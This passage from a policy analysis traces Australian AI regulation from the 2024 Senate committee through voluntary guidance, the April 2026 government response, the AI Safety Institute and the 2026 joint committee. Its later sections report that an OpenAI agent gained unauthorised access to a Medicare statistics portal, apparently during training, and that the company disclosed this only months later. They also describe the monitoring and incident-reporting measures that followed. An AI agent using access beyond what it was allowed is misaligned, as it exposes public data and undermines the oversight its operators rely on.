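In the Australian Greens' comments, Shoebridge was disappointed that the committee had not recommended an overarching national strategy. He thought its focus on high-risk AI left more common uses, which all carry some risk, without enough scrutiny. He proposed consultation on a strategy, guidance against the unfair use of contracts to obtain creative workers' work or likeness for AI, and a plan to limit the environmental effects of data centres. He also wanted the government to allow automated decisions without human intervention only where they would benefit the person affected. For example, a computer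 could approve a welfare payment by itself but not refuse one. Shoebridge was still criticising fragmented regulation in September 2026, when the Australian Greens (2026) announced his appointment as their AI spokesperson.

In his additional comments, Senator David Pocock (2024) supported all the committee's recommendations but wanted some to go "further, faster". He asked the government to fund a national AI safety centre in the next budget, strengthen copyright law and pay for a copyright register. He also wanted the government to prioritise the electoral communications bill, with amendments to ban AI in electoral material before the next federal election. McGrath and Reynolds opposed that bill's approach as a threat to free speech.

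Pocock was the only member to set a deadline for the mandatory guardrails, asking the government to prioritise legislation in the next sitting period. The government did not table its reply to the committee until 1 April 2026.

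## How did government guidance and policy respond?

The government kept publishing guidance but put off legislation. In October 2025 the Centre replaced its ten voluntary guardrails with six simpler practices, and six weeks later the government released a national AI plan that left out mandatory guardrails. Ministers returned to the idea of binding duties for AI developers in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent gained access to a government health data portal. Those duties would apply only to the companies that build the most advanced models.

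### The Voluntary AI Safety Standard

The standard came out before the committee's final report, so it was not a response to the committee's recommendations. The Centre wrote it for organisations of any size and for AI at any level of risk, whereas the mandatory guardrails would have applied only to high-risk AI.

The first nine guardrails are nearly identical in the two schemes. The tenth mandatory guardrail is a conformity assessment, whereas the Centre asked organisations to consult the people their AI affects and consider their needs, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness. Consultation can reveal problems that a technical test misses, such as a chatbot that confuses customers with limited English, but a business can ignore what it hears and still say it followed the standard.

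The nine shared guardrails would also have worked differently as law, because an AI Act could give a regulator the right to see an organisation's records, a right nobody has under the standard.

The Centre aimed the first version mainly at deployers and planned to cover developers more fully later, so most of the advice was for businesses that buy AI and often cannot examine the model or its training data. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, presented the standard and the proposals paper together in a release from the Australian Government (2024), saying, "Australians want stronger protections on AI, we've heard that, we've listened."

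### The Guidance for AI Adoption

In October 2025 the Centre replaced the standard with the Guidance for AI Adoption, which covers both developers and deployers. It has a short version for small organisations and beginners, and a longer one for governance and technical staff. Both use the same six practices:

1. decide who is accountable for AI
2. understand its impacts and plan for them, including how people can complain
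3. measure and manage its risks
4. share essential information, such as when customers are dealing with AI
5. test and monitor systems, and protect their data
6. maintain human control

Most of the old guardrails remain in this list, though some have been merged. The purpose changed more than the content. The department had presented the standard as preparation for a law, but no such law was planned when the new guidance came out.

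According to the Australian Government, the Centre also made its advice easier to use by adding editable AI policy templates and working with business.gov.au, the government's website for businesses, to simplify its resources. With TAFE NSW, a public training provider, it offered one million free places in a short online course based on the guidance. It was also preparing a website, ai.gov.au, to bring its guidance, training and examples together, and material for not-for-profit organisations.

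In December 2025 the Centre added *Being Clear About AI-Generated Content*, a guide to telling people when AI has produced or altered material. It covers visible labels, watermarks, and metadata, which is information about a file's origin stored in the file itself. For example, a shop could label an AI-generated product photo. The guide is also voluntary, so a shop that wants to pass the photo off as real can ignore it.

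### Testing a shop's chatbot

Suppose a bicycle shop with six staff buys a chatbot to answer customers' questions about delivery and returns. Under the 2024 standard, the owner would first decide what counts as acceptable performance, such as answering 95 out of 100 test questions about returns correctly and never inventing a discount. The owner would then run the test before launch, record the results and keep checking its answers afterwards.

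The short version of the 2025 guidance recommends much the same steps with less paperwork. The owner would ask the supplier for evidence of testing, try the chatbot on the shop's own questions and watch how it performed with customers. Human control would mean that staff could correct the chatbot, switch it off or take over a conversation. This is realistic for a small shop, but the supplier's test results may be a poor guide to how well the chatbot handles the shop's returns policy.

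The Centre cannot act if the owner does none of this, but other laws still apply. A customer whom the chatbot misleads about a refund may have a claim under the Australian Consumer Law, and a court might treat published guidance as some evidence of what a careful business would do. But the customer has to notice the mistake and pursue it after the harm has already happened.

The committee's proposed AI Act might not have required the test either, because a chatbot about bicycle returns is probably low-risk. Guidance may be enough for this shop. It is a much weaker substitute for legislation when an employer uses a CV scanner, because a biased scanner can keep people from getting jobs without their ever finding out why.

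### Has anyone followed the guidance?

In its April 2026 response, the government reported that 40 per cent of small and medium businesses had adopted AI. It did not report how many of them used the Centre's guidance, or whether those that did had fewer problems. The figure of one million course places counts places offered rather than people who finished the course.

The Responsible AI Index 2024, a survey the Centre commissioned, found that 78 per cent of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but only 29 per cent were. The survey predates the standard, so it does not measure the standard's effect. But it suggests that firms are poor judges of their own practice, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on self-assessment.

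### The retreat from mandatory guardrails

Husic lost his place in the ministry after the May 2025 election because of factional bargaining within Labor, not AI policy. Tim Ayres took over the industry portfolio. In August 2025, Husic called for an economy-wide AI Act, while Ayres preferred to rely on existing laws and amend them where necessary.

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, lent support to Ayres's position that same month. Its interim report on data and digital technology recommended that the government pause work on mandatory guardrails until it had finished reviewing the gaps in existing law. After that, guardrails should apply only to harms that existing laws could not deal with, and only where a law that treated all technologies alike would not work. This was close to the position of the Coalition senators who had dissented from the committee's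 report.

The Commission worried that hasty rules would duplicate existing law and hold back investment. It estimated that AI could add $116 billion to the economy over a decade. But that figure covers AI's possible benefit and not the cost of the guardrails, and the Commission did not show that requiring tests for a CV scanner would greatly reduce that benefit. It made a stronger case for reviewing existing law first, although the department had already consulted on the subject for two years and identified several gaps.

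The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan aimed to capture the economic opportunity of AI, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe. It did not include the ten mandatory guardrails. In the safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the government said it would continue to "update and introduce targeted laws where needed" and that every organisation using AI was responsible for identifying and responding to its harms. The plan therefore allowed for new legislation but did not commit the government to any.

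### The government response of April 2026

The government sorted the recommendations from the committee's two reports, along with proposals from the Greens and David Pocock, into seven themes. Under each theme it listed the recommendation numbers and described what it was already doing. It did not say which of these recommendations it accepted or rejected. The only recommendations it said it had accepted were two from the royal commission into Robodebt.

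Recommendation 1, for a dedicated AI Act, shares a theme with six of the committee's other final recommendations, three from the interim report and two of Pocock's proposals. Under that theme, the government wrote that "a comprehensive regulatory approach is essential" but that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, including privacy, consumer, workplace, online safety and anti-discrimination laws. It did not mention Option 3, the mandatory guardrails or a definition of high-risk AI.

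The government implicitly rejected Recommendation 1, along with the two recommendations on defining high-risk AI, which both assumed there would be an AI Act. It did not respond to the committee's argument against amending laws one at a time, so it is hard to tell whether the government disagreed or found an AI Act too difficult.

The response does describe some binding law. From 10 December 2026, organisations that the Privacy Act covers must state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they substantially automate and what personal information they use to make them. A rejected applicant could learn from the policy that an employer uses a CV scanner, but not why the scanner ranked them low. The government was still considering the right to a meaningful explanation that the committee had supported in Recommendation 11.

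The government also promised a "digital duty of care", which would require technology companies to prevent a range of online harms. This promise had become a bill by November 2026, when the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) covered the bill's provisions for risk assessments, child protection and complaints. The bill applies to online services, so it would do little about software that an employer uses privately to rank CVs.

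On AI at work, the government promised further talks with employers and unions but no specific change to the law. It cited research by Jobs and Skills Australia, a federal agency, which found that only 4 per cent of the workforce was in occupations highly exposed to automation and expected no major effect on employment for at least a decade. The agency based these findings on the capabilities of GPT-4, a 2023 model that was a poor guide to what AI could do by April 2026. The committee was concerned about job losses but had also asked for protection from unfair and unsafe uses of AI by employers.

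### A safety institute without regulatory powers

The government's main new measure on safety was the Australian AI Safety Institute, for which it provided $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The institute tests and monitors frontier models, advises ministers and regulators, and works with similar bodies overseas. In the Australian Government's announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Minister Ayres said it would "support timely actions to address potential risks".

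This partly gave Pocock and Good Ancestors Policy what they had wanted, and it separated safety testing from the Centre's job of promoting adoption. But the government said the institute "will not be a regulator". If it found a dangerous fault in a model, it could warn ministers and the public but could not order the company to withdraw the model. It would also need companies' cooperation to test models before release. The institute was set up slowly. In July 2026, Henry Fraser, of the Queensland University of Technology's law school, noted that the government had only recently appointed the institute's general manager.

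The government described the Centre's work mainly under capability and adoption, and its training programs under support for workers. It did not mention the Centre in its discussion of regulation, which fits the Centre's role, because templates and courses are not regulation. The omission also makes the response harder to defend as an answer to Recommendation 1, since the government did not present the Centre's guidance as the alternative to an AI Act.

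### New standards and the Medicare breach

By July 2026 the government was preparing to go further. In the media release *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and two ministers promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate the design of the standards, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The industry department, which houses the Centre, had coordinated the April response.

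Ministers also issued a list of safety priorities that month. According to Fraser, these included the digital duty of care, more privacy reform, AI safety at work, rules for automated government decisions, and consumer risks such as companies setting prices by tracking individual customers. Most of these priorities continued the policy of updating laws area by area.

An incident at OpenAI then changed the government's approach to frontier companies. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The company did not disclose the breach until September. The government ordered a rapid review, which made 18 recommendations. Albanese accepted all of them on 10 November, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). One was to consider making companies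 report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and another concerned criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules.

Albanese also announced legislation to set safety and security standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. They would also have to assess risks and disclose their safety and security frameworks, according to White in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. A new regulator would enforce the standards and could seek significant penalties. In *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, Mills (2026) expected the legislation in early 2027 and noted that the government had not yet specified the civil penalties.

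The breach is good evidence for mandatory reporting, because the government went about three months without knowing that an AI agent had entered one of its systems. It is weaker evidence for the AI Act that the committee proposed in 2024, because a conformity assessment before release might have come too late. OpenAI responded by adding monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet improperly, which suggests that the breach happened during training. The November proposal deals better with such a breach, since its security duties would apply during development.

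The Centre's guidance could hardly have prevented the breach, because it is meant mainly for Australian organisations adopting AI, not for an American laboratory training its own models. The November proposal would also do little for people treated unfairly by an employer's CV scanner, unless the fault lay in a frontier model and the new standards covered that fault.

### The 2026 joint committee

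Both houses of parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had not yet disclosed the breach, so the inquiry did not begin as a response to it.

The joint committee sent Albanese its early advice in a letter on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The committee also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory incident reporting. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s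 letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter, and one senator's concern about interference.

The final report followed in late November, with more than 40 recommendations. The joint committee supported an AI Safety Regulator, which Albanese had already announced, and a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It wanted employers to consult workers before introducing AI. It also proposed a way to enforce payment to creators whose work trains AI models, with penalties for companies that don't comply. Labor and the Coalition backed the search for a new payment scheme, but the music industry opposed any change to copyright law, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026).

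In Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*, Jo Gaines, an executive at the software company Asana, welcomed the report's call for a "risk-based framework" built on transparency, accountability and human oversight. Those principles resemble the 2024 guardrails, but a government could put them into an AI Act, amendments to existing laws or more guidance. The safety regulator Albanese announced would supervise frontier companies and not every business with a high-risk use of AI, so its announcement does not show which of these options the government would choose.

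For smaller businesses, the joint committee recommended the kind of help the Centre already gives. Recommendation 44 is that the government work with unions and industry to help organisations, especially smaller ones, become more productive with AI. The committee also recommended programs and awareness campaigns. Justin Allen of Huntress, a cybersecurity company, objected that the recommendations for small businesses concentrated on productivity and neglected security, although attackers can use a small supplier to reach a larger target. His objection is fair, even though Huntress sells security services.

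None of the recommendations had become law when the report came out, and the government had yet to reply to them.
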